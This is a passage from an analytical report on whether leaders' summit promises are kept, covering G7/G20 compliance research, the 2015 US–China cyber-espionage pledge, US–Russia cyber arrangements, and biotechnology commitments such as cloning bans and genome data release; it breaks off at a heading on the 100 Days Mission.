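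Dates also make failure visible. If leaders promise to "increase climate finance", a government with a few new programmes could be scored as fully compliant, because nobody has defined how much is enough. If they instead promise $100 billion in five years, analysts can work out each member's share for the first year from the size of its economy. A government that raises 80 percent of its share has measurably fallen short, though it may have paid more than it would have under the vaguer promise.

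The same reasoning could explain why promises with a stated sum have the lowest compliance in the table. Warren found a similar but smaller pattern in the G7, where compliance with climate finance promises averaged 68 percent, five percentage points below the average for all climate promises.

The outcome measure may make the problem worse. Rapson and Kirton's average rates count only full compliance. If their regression does the same, a government that is 80 percent of the way to a dated target counts as a failure, just like one that did nothing. It would get half marks in the climate averages. The scoring method can't be the whole explanation, because Kirton and Rapson gave half marks for partial compliance and still found that dates went with lower scores.

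The manual counts a promise as having a multi-year timetable if it refers to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Leaders can therefore set a deadline just by mentioning the goals in a promise about development. Kirton and Rapson found that promises that mention developing countries have almost 10 percent lower compliance. Some of the harm that appears to come from long timetables may therefore come from the difficulty of development promises.

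Leaders may also put dates on promises that require more of them, as the argument about depth suggests. Kirton and Rapson say that a date makes compliance harder, but that leaders may reasonably want one anyway. A lower compliance score doesn't mean that a promise had less effect, so it isn't a good reason to leave dates out.

Distant deadlines are probably best avoided unless something is also due sooner. The Global Solutions Initiative's *G20 performance on climate change* (2019) calls multi-year timetables a "strong inhibitor" of compliance and advises against them unless there are nearer deadlines too. Warren similarly recommends one-year benchmarks alongside the G7's net-zero targets for 2050.

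Naming who will carry out a promise may also help. In Bracht and Nguyen's G20 analysis, promises with multi-year timetables had much higher compliance when they also named an agent, such as a country or a fund, to carry them out. But the analysis covered only 59 cases, and its estimates imply a score above the maximum of +1 for such promises. A positive effect is plausible, but not one as large as they estimate.

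### Monitoring and enforcement

Verification hooks are the least tested feature. *G20 Compliance on Commitments by Catalyst Type* (Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov, 2018) gives an average score of +0.64, or 82 percent, for G20 promises with a self-accountability mechanism and +0.37, or about 69 percent, for those with a timeline. However, analysts had scored only four of the 19 promises with a self-accountability mechanism, so the first average is based on just those four. Cormier's estimates for accountability mechanisms in the G8 are also positive, but the effect is significant in only one of the two main models.

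*G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton 2026) lists features that go with higher compliance for 12 G20 subjects. It lists self-monitoring for gender equality, follow-up for employment, and planned reviews by the leaders for economic policy. It also lists ministers' meetings for four subjects, strong verbs for three, and deadlines for two.

Such a list will include some flukes. The manual lists more than 20 possible catalysts, and testing 20 of them on 12 subjects means 240 comparisons. Even if no catalyst had any effect, about 12 of those comparisons would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance. Many of the subjects also have few scored promises, including reform of international financial institutions, which has 11 and is one of the two subjects where deadlines appear to help.

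Research on treaties offers another view of monitoring because it measures results rather than government activity. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security mostly had no measurable effect. Poirier and Hoffman summarise the review for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (2023).

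Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only one of the four design features studied that went with better results. The other three were complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Enforcement here means penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies. This finding supports Downs and colleagues over the managerial school.

That is discouraging for joint statements, which can include reporting and peer review but almost never penalties. Reporting may still be useful, though. Governments may accept close monitoring mainly where they expect trouble, which would make treaties with monitoring look less effective than they are, for the same reason that promises with deadlines do. Outsiders can also use required reports to check whether a government kept its word, even if reporting doesn't change what the government does.

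Trade treaties are among the most effective treaties, but summit promises on trade have relatively low compliance. Rapson and Kirton found that the odds of compliance were 24 percent lower for trade promises in the G7, and in Kirton's list these promises average 67 percent in the G20, below the overall average of 71 percent. One possible reason is enforcement, since breaking a trade treaty can bring retaliatory tariffs and breaking a summit promise on trade brings no penalty. But the treaty studies measured outcomes and the summit scores measure action, so the two aren't directly comparable.

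More encouragingly for summits, treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text each time they have to accommodate another country. The G7's higher rate of full compliance fits this pattern, although its members also differ from the rest of the G20 in wealth and political system.

Studies also found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing a treaty may itself change how governments behave. A joint statement has no ratification stage, but leaders' staff do negotiate it, so it could have some of the same influence.

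## Did the leaders' agreements on cyber operations hold?

Between 2013 and 2021, US presidents made three agreements on cyber operations with the leaders of China and Russia. In 2013, Obama and Putin agreed to set up emergency communication links. In September 2015, Obama and Xi reached an agreement on hacking to steal trade secrets, which is the best documented of the three. In 2021, Joe Biden and Putin agreed to hold talks on ransomware. None of the agreements banned ordinary spying between governments.

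### What Obama and Xi promised

American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers, some of them army officers, were stealing designs and business plans from US companies. On 16 September 2015, Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. News reports that summer suggested that the United States would soon sanction Chinese officials and state-owned companies. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit, so China sent a senior party official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate, as Segal and Laskai recount in *A New Old Threat*.

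The White House published the result in its *FACT SHEET* (2015) on 25 September, and China's foreign ministry published its own list of outcomes the next day, according to USITO's *State Visit Outcomes Include US-China Cyber Space Cooperation*.

In the American text, neither government "will conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property, such as trade secrets and confidential business plans, if the aim is to give companies or whole industries a competitive advantage.

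In the pledge, "knowingly" applies only to support, so a government breaks it whenever its own officers steal trade secrets. But if contractors or friendly criminals do the stealing, the government can say it didn't know. This is a large gap, because many Chinese hacking groups have unclear ties to the state. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it thought were based in China or served Chinese interests. *Redline Drawn* (2016), FireEye's report, describes a mix of military units, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and says the company often can't tell how far the government directs them.

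The condition about intent leaves another gap. Hackers who copy navigation software from an aerospace company could pass it to the Chinese air force, which would be ordinary espionage, or to a Chinese manufacturer, which would break the pledge. The break-in would look the same either way. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) describes this as a grey zone. The pledge also did not cover some of the most damaging hacks of the period, such as the theft of more than 20 million people's data from the US government's personnel office, which officials had traced to China.

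Obama and Xi also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cyber incidents promptly, and they set up three channels for follow-up: a dialogue between ministers, a hotline and a group of senior experts on rules for state behaviour. They set a deadline for the ministers' dialogue, specified which ministries would take part and gave it the job of reviewing the "timeliness and quality of responses" to those requests. This review provided a way to verify police cooperation, but the ministers had no instruction to measure theft, so the main pledge had no means of verification.

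### Which parts met on time

| Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers' dialogue | By the end of 2015, then twice a year | Met in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016. A successor met in October 2017 |
| Hotline | No date | Procedures agreed in June 2016, in operation by December 2016 |
| Experts' group | No date | First met in May 2016 |

The ministers first met on 1 December 2015, a month before the deadline. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), they agreed on guidelines for what a request for help should contain and how quickly the other side should answer. They also promised to settle the hotline's procedures before they met again and planned a joint exercise for the spring, which took place in April 2016.

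They kept that promise too. "The World and Japan" Database's *Joint Summary of Outcomes* (2016) records that in June the two sides agreed on a work plan for the hotline and decided to test it before September. The hotline had launched by the third meeting, on 7 December 2016, six weeks before Obama left office. The ministers also repeated the pledge on commercial theft. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) records that they recommended that the dialogue meet "each year", half as often as Obama and Xi had set.

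Under Trump, cyber issues became one of four subjects in a new dialogue, along with drugs, fugitives and the return of migrants, which met on 4 October 2017. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) repeats the 2015 pledge, including the word "knowingly", and confirms that both sides intended to keep the hotline. The ministers hoped to make enough progress to meet again in 2018, but they don't seem to have done so. Regular ministerial contact under the agreement therefore lasted about two years.

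The experts' group first met on 11 May 2016, according to *U.S., China cyber group holds first talks since September pact* (Mohammed, 2016). It was supposed to meet twice a year but seems never to have met again, and the summary of the ministers' December 2016 meeting doesn't mention it. An earlier working group ended in 2014, when China walked out because US prosecutors had charged five of its army officers with hacking.

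Holding the meetings on schedule did not guarantee help with actual cases. In November 2017, a month after the ministers had met and promised timely responses, US prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm, Boyusec, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the satellite navigation company Trimble. *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Goldsmith and Williams, 2018) notes that the United States had first asked China for assistance and received "no meaningful response".

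### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence on the hacking itself comes from FireEye's June 2016 report. The company's analysts used client investigations, a monitoring service and data from its security products to look for successful break-ins by the 72 groups from early 2013 to May 2016. They found 262, of which 182 were in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries and territories.

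The number of active break-ins recorded by FireEye fell by over 90 percent, from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Activity dropped further in the weeks before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity. The company concluded that the agreement was "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been under way for years. Comparing April 2014 with May 2016 would therefore overstate the agreement's effect, because much of the decline came before it.

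FireEye's monthly graph must count each break-in again for every month the hackers remained active, because around 60 new break-ins a month would have passed its total of 262 in less than five months. Some of the fall could therefore have come from companies finding intruders and removing them. The counts for the last few months may also be too low, because companies often discover a break-in long after it starts.

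FireEye's data depended on who its customers were. The company also counted all break-ins, including ordinary espionage, which the pledge did not cover. A fall in such espionage would therefore have looked like compliance, and a group that switched from spying on the US government to stealing trade secrets would not have changed the total.

FireEye did report that 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between late 2015 and mid-2016, after the agreement. Three of them got into four companies involved in making semiconductors, but FireEye saw no data leave. Another group had been inside a US technology company since August 2015 and was gathering files on navigation software, probably to send them out. None of this clearly violates the pledge, but the semiconductor break-ins suggest that the government was still interested in commercial secrets.

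Christopher Porter, FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, later made a stronger case for the agreement in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* (2017). He reports that theft of American intellectual property fell rapidly to near zero after September 2015, and that an internal FireEye study found a dramatic drop in attacks on Western companies doing genetic research. The drop in those attacks is more persuasive evidence than the overall count, since genetic technology was a priority in China's five-year plan and has obvious commercial value. But Porter gives no figures for that drop, and other researchers can't check an internal study.

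Porter also thinks that private security companies helped the agreement last. The two governments had left monitoring out of the text, but the companies did it anyway. They could show that hacking was falling overall, which kept a few ambiguous incidents from dominating the debate in Washington.

### American officials say China broke the pledge

In June 2016 a US official told Reuters that the government was still assessing whether China was fully complying with the agreement (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016). By spring 2018 the US Trade Representative was claiming, in a report that helped to justify new tariffs, that China had violated it. That July, the State Department still said only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence (Mitchell, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*, 2018).

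In November 2018, a reporter asked Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, whether China was violating the agreement. "We think they are," Joyce replied (Bing, *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*), but he added that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015. China's foreign ministry said the accusation had no factual basis.

The following month, the U.S. Department of Justice charged two members of a hacking group called APT10, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security and conducted hacking campaigns from about 2006 to 2018. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein listed victims in fields such as banking, biotechnology, mining and car manufacturing, and said the activity "violates the commitment" of 2015. Britain, which had its own agreement with China,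 made the same complaint, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

In 2020 prosecutors charged two more hackers, who had allegedly stolen data from hundreds of targets over more than ten years and searched for research on Covid-19 treatments and vaccines. *Assistant Attorney General John C. Demers Remarks for Press Conference* cites a Massachusetts medical device company that lost source code around the time it was trying to keep that code from a Chinese business partner. The hackers worked partly for the ministry and partly for themselves, and one had allegedly tried to extort $15,000 from a victim. The word "knowingly" in the agreement matters a great deal with hackers like these, because China could say it had no part in the thefts they committed for profit.

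An indictment sets out what prosecutors believe they can prove, and none of these hackers has stood trial. Both campaigns also began before the pledge, so some of the conduct charged could not have broken it. Goldsmith and Williams found several incidents in the 2017 and 2018 indictments that happened after the pledge. They also cite the theft of over 300 million passport numbers and other data from the hotel company Marriott. This is a weaker example because records of who stayed where are valuable to a spy agency, and it is hard to see how they would help a Chinese company compete.

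Together, the cases make it very likely that China broke the pledge, at least from 2017 on. They can't show how much commercial theft there was, because prosecutors choose which cases to bring and many victims never discover the theft.

### Why did the hacking fall?

The May 2014 indictment of the five army officers best matches the timing of the decline's start. It came just after FireEye's count had passed 70, and the count started falling within weeks. In the Reuters interview, FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, partly credited the indictment, along with the later threat of sanctions and the embarrassment of a 2013 report that had exposed the officers' unit. Goldsmith and Williams doubt that indictments did much, because the officers would probably never see an American courtroom and the harm to China was tiny compared with the billions of dollars it could gain from theft.

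The sanctions threat came too late to have started the decline. Obama signed the order allowing such sanctions in April 2015, and reports that he might use it against China appeared that August. The threat does explain why China agreed to the pledge, and probably some of the drop that summer. Obama kept the option of sanctions open after the talks with Xi, asking, "are words followed by actions?" (NDTV's *Obama Announces Understanding With China's Xi on Cyber Espionage*). But by the end of 2018, the United States had not imposed sanctions on China for commercial hacking. The Treasury had reportedly blocked them in the APT10 case to protect trade talks.

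China's own reforms could account for a gradual fall in activity across many groups. Xi had been cracking down on corruption since early 2013, which made it riskier for army hackers to steal for companies on the side. He took personal charge of cyber policy in February 2014. FireEye gives these reforms a large role, as do Goldsmith and Williams. But the biggest change, a new military branch that took over cyber operations, came only on 31 December 2015. It could have affected earlier activity only if units had been winding down in preparation.

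The fourth possibility is that much of the hacking became harder to see. Segal and Laskai suggest that China may have already been planning to move economic espionage from easily detected army units to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security, and that it used the agreement to get diplomatic credit for the change. The later indictments fit this well, since they mostly name hackers with ties to the ministry. APT10 broke into companies that manage other businesses' computer systems, so one intrusion could give it access to many clients' networks. It was allegedly active throughout the years when FireEye's count was falling.

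Porter accepts that FireEye may have missed some intrusions, but thinks it almost impossible that theft could have continued at its old level without any victim or security company noticing. FireEye's customers included more than half of the Fortune 500. Joyce, who had access to secret intelligence, also said attacks had dropped. Better concealment therefore probably explains part of the fall but not all of it.

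The fall in other countries also suggests that the pledge was not the main cause. FireEye saw fewer break-ins in the 25 other places too, though none of them had a similar promise from China in mid-2014. Meanwhile, Chinese groups were hacking more in Russia and parts of Asia. China seems to have been changing its priorities more broadly than an agreement with one country would require.

The timing suggests that American pressure and Chinese reforms caused most of the drop in commercial theft, and that the pledge may have helped keep it low for a year or two. This is consistent with Segal and Laskai's other explanation for the return of hacking, that China had less to gain from keeping its word once Trump had imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment.

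### The pledge spreads to the G20

China soon made similar promises to other countries, including Britain in 2015 and Australia and Canada in 2017. The most important extension came in November 2015, when the G20 (2015) leaders met in Antalya, Turkey. Their communiqué affirms that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. (ICT stands for information and communications technology.)

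Obama said the United States had drafted the G20's cyber norms, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. The White House's *G-20 Summit in Antalya, Turkey* (2015) presents the norms as building on his earlier deal with Xi. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) argues that this order mattered because Obama was more likely to win a concession from China in private talks than in a room of 20 leaders, and the others could follow easily once the two largest powers had agreed.

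The G20 dropped "knowingly", which makes its version stricter on paper because a government can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know what its contractors were doing. But the leaders also replaced "will" with "should", created no dialogue, hotline or reporting duty for the norm, and gave nobody the job of checking whether members followed it.

The available figures rule out the possibility that states largely stopped hacking companies after Antalya. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that cyber operations against private firms have quadrupled since 2015. Advanced economies accounted for 60 percent of reported cases in 2014, but by 2020 most were in emerging economies. Some of the increase must come from better detection and reporting, and we can't tell from the figures what would have happened without the norm.

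### What is left of it in 2026

Neither government appears to have formally withdrawn from the 2015 agreement, but both have stopped treating it as central to their relations. After meeting Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Trump told reporters that they had discussed cyberattacks and spying. Xi had brought up American attacks on China, and Trump commented, "what they do, we do too", according to Defense One's *Trump says he and Xi talked US, Chinese cyberattacks, spying* (2026).

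CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* calls this an unusual public concession and notes that neither government's readout mentioned cyberattacks, though China announced a dialogue on AI. In December 2025, to protect a trade deal, the Trump administration had also paused plans for sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone networks.

Trump's remark did not directly contradict the 2015 pledge, which covers neither of the two hacking campaigns that most worry US officials. Salt Typhoon is spying, and Volt Typhoon has put hackers inside energy and water systems that China might want to disrupt in a war. But the pledge depended on a distinction between spying, which every state does, and stealing for companies, which the United States said it did not do. By saying that both sides do the same things, Trump made that distinction harder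 to defend. The threat of sanctions that first got China to negotiate has also lost much of its force.

### Obama and Putin's communication links

Obama and Putin had reached a more limited agreement two years before the deal with Xi. In a joint statement at the G8 summit in Northern Ireland on 17 June 2013, they set out to reduce the risk that one side would mistake a cyber incident for an attack by the other, but neither leader promised to give up any kind of hacking.

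The plan had three communication links:

- The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about threats.
- Officials could ask about a suspicious incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had handled messages about missiles and arms control since the 1980s.
- A direct telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official at Russia's Security Council.

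The leaders also created a working group on cyber threats. It was easy to set up because it was part of a commission that already managed many areas of US–Russian cooperation, but this also made it dependent on the commission. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the United States suspended the commission's work, and the group stopped less than a year after the summit.

The link through the nuclear centres survived. It didn't need regular meetings or good relations, and its staff were on duty around the clock for other reasons. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering with the vote, as NBC News and other American outlets later reported. In the message, the administration reminded Russia that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace.

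The link carried a message, as the leaders had promised, but no one can say whether the warning worked. American officials saw no successful attempt to change vote counts on election day, but Russia may never have planned one. Obama had also warned Putin in person in September, and the US government had publicly accused Russia in early October. By the time the message went out, Russian hackers had already stolen the Democratic Party emails whose release was so damaging.

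### Biden and Putin's talks on ransomware

In May 2021 a criminal group that American officials believed was operating from Russia attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company shut down a fuel pipeline that supplied much of the US East Coast. Biden raised the problem with Putin in Geneva on 16 June.

Biden and Putin's joint statement that day was about nuclear weapons and did not mention hacking. The leaders described their understanding on cyber issues only in separate press conferences afterwards. Biden said that experts from both countries would discuss which targets should be off limits and follow up on particular cases. He had also given Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure, such as energy and water, that nobody should attack. Putin confirmed that there would be consultations but did not publicly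 accept the list. Because there was no agreed text, there was no deadline or test of success.

The experts did start talking, and the first serious case came within weeks. In early July the Russian-speaking group REvil attacked customers of the software company Kaseya, affecting up to 1,500 businesses. Biden called Putin and asked Russia to act. REvil's websites disappeared a few days later, came back in September and went down again in October after an operation by the United States and its partners. American officials meanwhile passed names and other information to Russia through the experts' channel.

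On 14 January 2022, Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had raided the homes of 14 suspected REvil members at the request of the United States and seized more than 400 million roubles, along with foreign currency and 20 cars. A US official said one of those arrested was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline. The raids were the clearest result of the Geneva understanding and a real departure from the Russian government's long tolerance of such groups.

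The timing of the arrests made them look like a bargaining move. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine, and on the day it announced the arrests, hackers defaced dozens of Ukrainian government websites. Russia also gave up little by making the arrests, since REvil had already collapsed.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and the talks ended. In April a Russian Security Council official said the United States had closed the channel. The prosecutions continued without American help, mainly over stolen payment card data rather than the attacks on American companies. In October 2024 a Russian court sentenced four of the men to prison terms of four and a half to six years. Four others received five-year sentences in June 2025 but were released because they had already spent long enough in detention.

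## What became of leaders' promises on biotechnology?

Leaders have promised to close a weapons programme, ban a use of cloning, open up genetic data and speed up vaccine development. Very different people were responsible for carrying out the four promises in this table, and outsiders could check some of the promises far more easily than others.

| Promise | Who had to act | How anyone could check |
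|---|---|---|
| End the Soviet biological weapons programme (1992) | Russia's president and military | Not at first. Officials added site visits that September |
| Prohibit cloning to create a child (1997) | Each member's government and parliament | Look for a law |
| Make raw human genome data freely available (2000) | Scientists and companies | Look in public databases |
| Have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days (2021) | Governments, companies and research funders | Count the days, or read a secretariat's yearly report |

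### Yeltsin's promise to end the weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its programme to 40 or 50 facilities, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of these facilities, defected to Britain. American and British leaders then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to close the programme, but he denied that it existed.

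In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, admitted to "a lag in implementing" the convention. According to Leitenberg, he also promised George H. W. Bush and John Major that he would abolish the programme and dismiss the officials who had run it. Neither promise appears in the declaration that Major and Yeltsin signed on 30 January, in which the two governments only "reaffirm their strong commitment" to the convention (*Mr Major's Joint Declaration with the Russian Federation*, John Major Archive, 1992). *Mr Major's Commons Statement on President Yeltsin* (1992) covers nuclear cuts and a new telephone link but does not mention biological weapons. These promises therefore had no agreed public wording that anyone could hold Yeltsin to.

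On 11 April Yeltsin issued a decree that banned biological programmes that violated the convention. But the officials kept their jobs, and after more scientists defected, the United States and Britain concluded that the work was continuing.

American and British officials took their complaints to Moscow, where they agreed a joint statement with Russia on 10 and 11 September. No president or prime minister signed it. An American under secretary of state, a senior British official and a Russian deputy foreign minister led the delegations, according to the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). Their text was much more exact than the leaders' declaration:

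- Russia would accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and recording.
- It would provide information on request about what it had dismantled.
- Independent scientists would help investigate suspected violations.
- Working groups would address nine other subjects, the first of which was visits to military sites.

The governments agreed only to have a working group address the question of opening the Russian defence ministry's facilities, although Leitenberg writes that Russia had committed itself to opening them. American officials were still optimistic. One told reporters that he left Moscow more confident that the Russian military would follow civilian orders (Dybvik, *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program*, 1992).

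### What the inspectors saw

David Kelly, a British scientist who took part in all the visits, described them in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002*. The first visit, in November 1992, was to Pasechnik's old institute in St Petersburg, where Russian academics were holding an inquiry that Yeltsin had ordered. The American and British observers ended up asking the questions while the Russians watched. The inquiry found nothing wrong with the institute's current work, which frustrated the observers.

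Joint American and British teams visited Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. (A British minister counted five sites in Hansard (1994), the record of Parliament, but the figure in a later Hansard answer was four. The fifth was probably the St Petersburg institute.) At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, the teams saw large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing aerosols and space for filling weapons. This was good evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, but it couldn't show whether Russia was still breaking it.

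Access was also less free than the statement had promised. A follow-up agreement on commercial secrets in May 1993 limited sampling and recording. The teams could visit only four sites, and Russia defined each one by its legal boundaries. To enter a neighbouring facility, inspectors had to give up another site on their list.

Russia insisted on visits in return, and in early 1994 its inspectors went to three American sites and one British one. The drug company Pfizer, which owned two of them, was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene. In 1997 the G8 leaders promised to complete a verification mechanism for the convention as soon as possible, and Bill Clinton and Yeltsin urged the same in the White House's *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention* (1998). But in July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added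 one. Kelly thinks the industry's anger at the inspections, which were meant to carry out an earlier promise, contributed to the rejection.

The talks stalled over access to military sites and Russia's account of its past programme, which the United States and Britain found badly incomplete. The last meeting was in October 1995. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for making the talks fail and Yeltsin for losing interest despite repeated appeals from Clinton. Kelly sees a lack of resolve on all sides. The last document was an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister to the US Secretary of State, who never answered it. By then, the United States and Britain had other business with Russia that looked more likely to succeed.

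The visits did lead to the destruction of some equipment at Obolensk. Berdsk and Omutninsk also changed their work, but Kelly can't tell how much the inspections contributed, and Russia's economic collapse was pushing institutes towards civilian work anyway. American and European money to convert the civilian facilities also gave outsiders access to them, and Leitenberg considers the later work there legitimate.

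Russia's three main military biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, and in April 2021 the State Department concluded that Russia still had an offensive biological weapons programme, according to NDU Press (2023). NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that Russia denies this.

### The Denver promise on human cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. They had made her by somatic cell nuclear transfer, putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Four months later, in one sentence of the *Denver Summit of the Eight, Final Communique* (1997), G8 leaders agreed on the need for "appropriate domestic measures and close international cooperation" to prohibit using the technique to create a child.

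Negotiators had weakened the sentence in the last week. The G8 Research Group's *Draft Communiqué* (1997), a leaked version from 14 June, calls for "domestic legislation" and aims for a "universal moratorium". The final text has "measures" instead of "legislation" and omits the moratorium. The leaders set no deadline and assigned no body to follow up. The promise was still easy to check, because whether a country prohibits cloning a child is a yes-or-no question.

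| Member | Explicit national ban |
|---|---|
| Germany | 1990 |
| Britain | 1990, with a gap closed in December 2001 |
| Japan | November 2000 |
| Russia | May 2002, for five years. It lapsed in 2007 and Russia renewed it in 2010 |
| Italy | February 2004 |
| Canada | March 2004 |
| France | August 2004 |
| United States | No federal ban |

None of the six members without a ban passed one in the first year, but seven years later only the United States still had no ban. A compliance score covering only the first year would have made the promise look like a failure.

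Britain's 1990 law left a gap on human cloning because the technology later changed. Down To Earth's *Ban on human cloning* (1997) reported that Britain already had a ban, and most people believed it did. But in November 2001 a judge ruled that the law did not cover embryos made by the method that had produced Dolly the sheep. Parliament passed a new law within three weeks.

The Denver sentence probably had little to do with most of these laws. Dolly had alarmed governments, and the four EU countries in the G8 had made a firmer promise a few days earlier, when the European Council stressed its members' determination to take "all measures necessary to prohibit human cloning". That October the leaders of the Council of Europe, a larger body, also promised a ban. It became a treaty protocol, which France and Italy signed in January 1998.

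### Why the United States passed no ban

Clinton acted on human cloning before the Denver summit. He barred federal funding for it in March 1997, and on 9 June he sent Congress a bill to ban using cloning to create a human being (Clinton, *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*, 1997).

Hardly anyone in Congress wanted to allow cloned babies, but members disagreed about cloned embryos, which some scientists hoped to use in medical research. Clinton's bill would have banned placing a cloned embryo in a woman's womb and left the research legal. Opponents of abortion objected that the bill would let scientists create embryos as long as they destroyed them. According to a note in the files of Clinton's Domestic Policy Council, the wording of the bill's definitions also implied that a human being comes into existence when the embryo enters the womb.

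In February 1998 a broader Republican ban failed a procedural vote in the Senate, 42 to 54. The House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never voted on either bill. Both sides supported the part that the leaders had promised, but each preferred no law to the other side's.

The United States did have some "measures". In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration announced that anyone trying to clone a person would need its permission, a requirement that is a real obstacle to human cloning but does not prohibit it.

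The same dispute spoiled the promised international cooperation. France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning children, but the United States refused to support one that left embryo cloning legal (C-Fam, *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN*). After more than two years of deadlock, the UN's legal committee turned to a non-binding declaration (McCook, *UN proposes cloning compromise*). The General Assembly adopted one in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with the United States in favour and Britain against.

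Nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned child in any country. That includes the United States, which has no federal ban on cloning people, so the bans elsewhere can't be the main reason. Cloning is very inefficient in animals, and most scientists consider it far too dangerous to try with people.

### Clinton and Blair on the human genome

On 14 March 2000, Clinton and Blair declared in their *Joint Statement by President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair* (2000) that raw data on the human genome "should be made freely available to scientists everywhere". They praised researchers who were already releasing their data and encouraged others to do the same. Neither leader promised to do anything, so the text would barely count as a commitment under the Toronto researchers' rules.

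The statement was also an extreme case of a shallow promise, because it described what the two countries' scientists were already doing. Since 1996, the main funders of the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all human DNA, had required their researchers to publish new sequences within 24 hours. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Dr. Neal Lane* (2000), Clinton's science adviser explained that the statement endorsed this policy, required nobody to release anything and did not change patent law.

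The Nasdaq biotechnology index fell more than 12 percent that day as investors worried about access to genetic data, according to CNNfn's *Genomics shares slammed amid concerns over access to genetic data* (2000). Celera, the company racing the public project, lost 19 percent of its value, and its competitor Incyte lost 27 percent (Lewis, *Clinton, Blair Stoke Debate on Gene Data*).

Much of the crash was due to a misunderstanding. BioCentury's *$10.4B knocked off genomics stocks* (2000) blames false media reports that the US patent office had decided that genes could not be patented. The market was already nervous. Biotechnology shares had risen 81 percent in two months and had been falling since 6 March, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Wall Street and the commercial exploitation of the human genome* (2000). Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that the index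 regained 3 percent the next day. The crash is therefore poor evidence that the statement changed policy, but it shows that a vague summit text can be costly when nobody has prepared its audience.

The public project kept releasing its data. On 26 June Clinton and Blair celebrated the first survey of the whole genome, which the project and Celera had each completed (the White House's *President Clinton Announces The Completion Of The First Survey* (2000)). But Celera did not adopt the 24-hour rule, although Lane had told reporters that the company agreed with the principle and that only the method and timing were undecided. When Celera published its results in 2001, it kept the data on its own website and restricted their use. It did not put them in the public database until 2005.

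The delay in making Celera's gene data public seems to have held back later work. In 2013, the economist Heidi Williams reported 20 to 30 percent less subsequent research and product development on genes that Celera had sequenced first than on genes that were public from the start. This is a strong argument for open data. The openness was mostly due to the 1996 rule, which funders could enforce by withholding grants.

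### The 100 Days Mission

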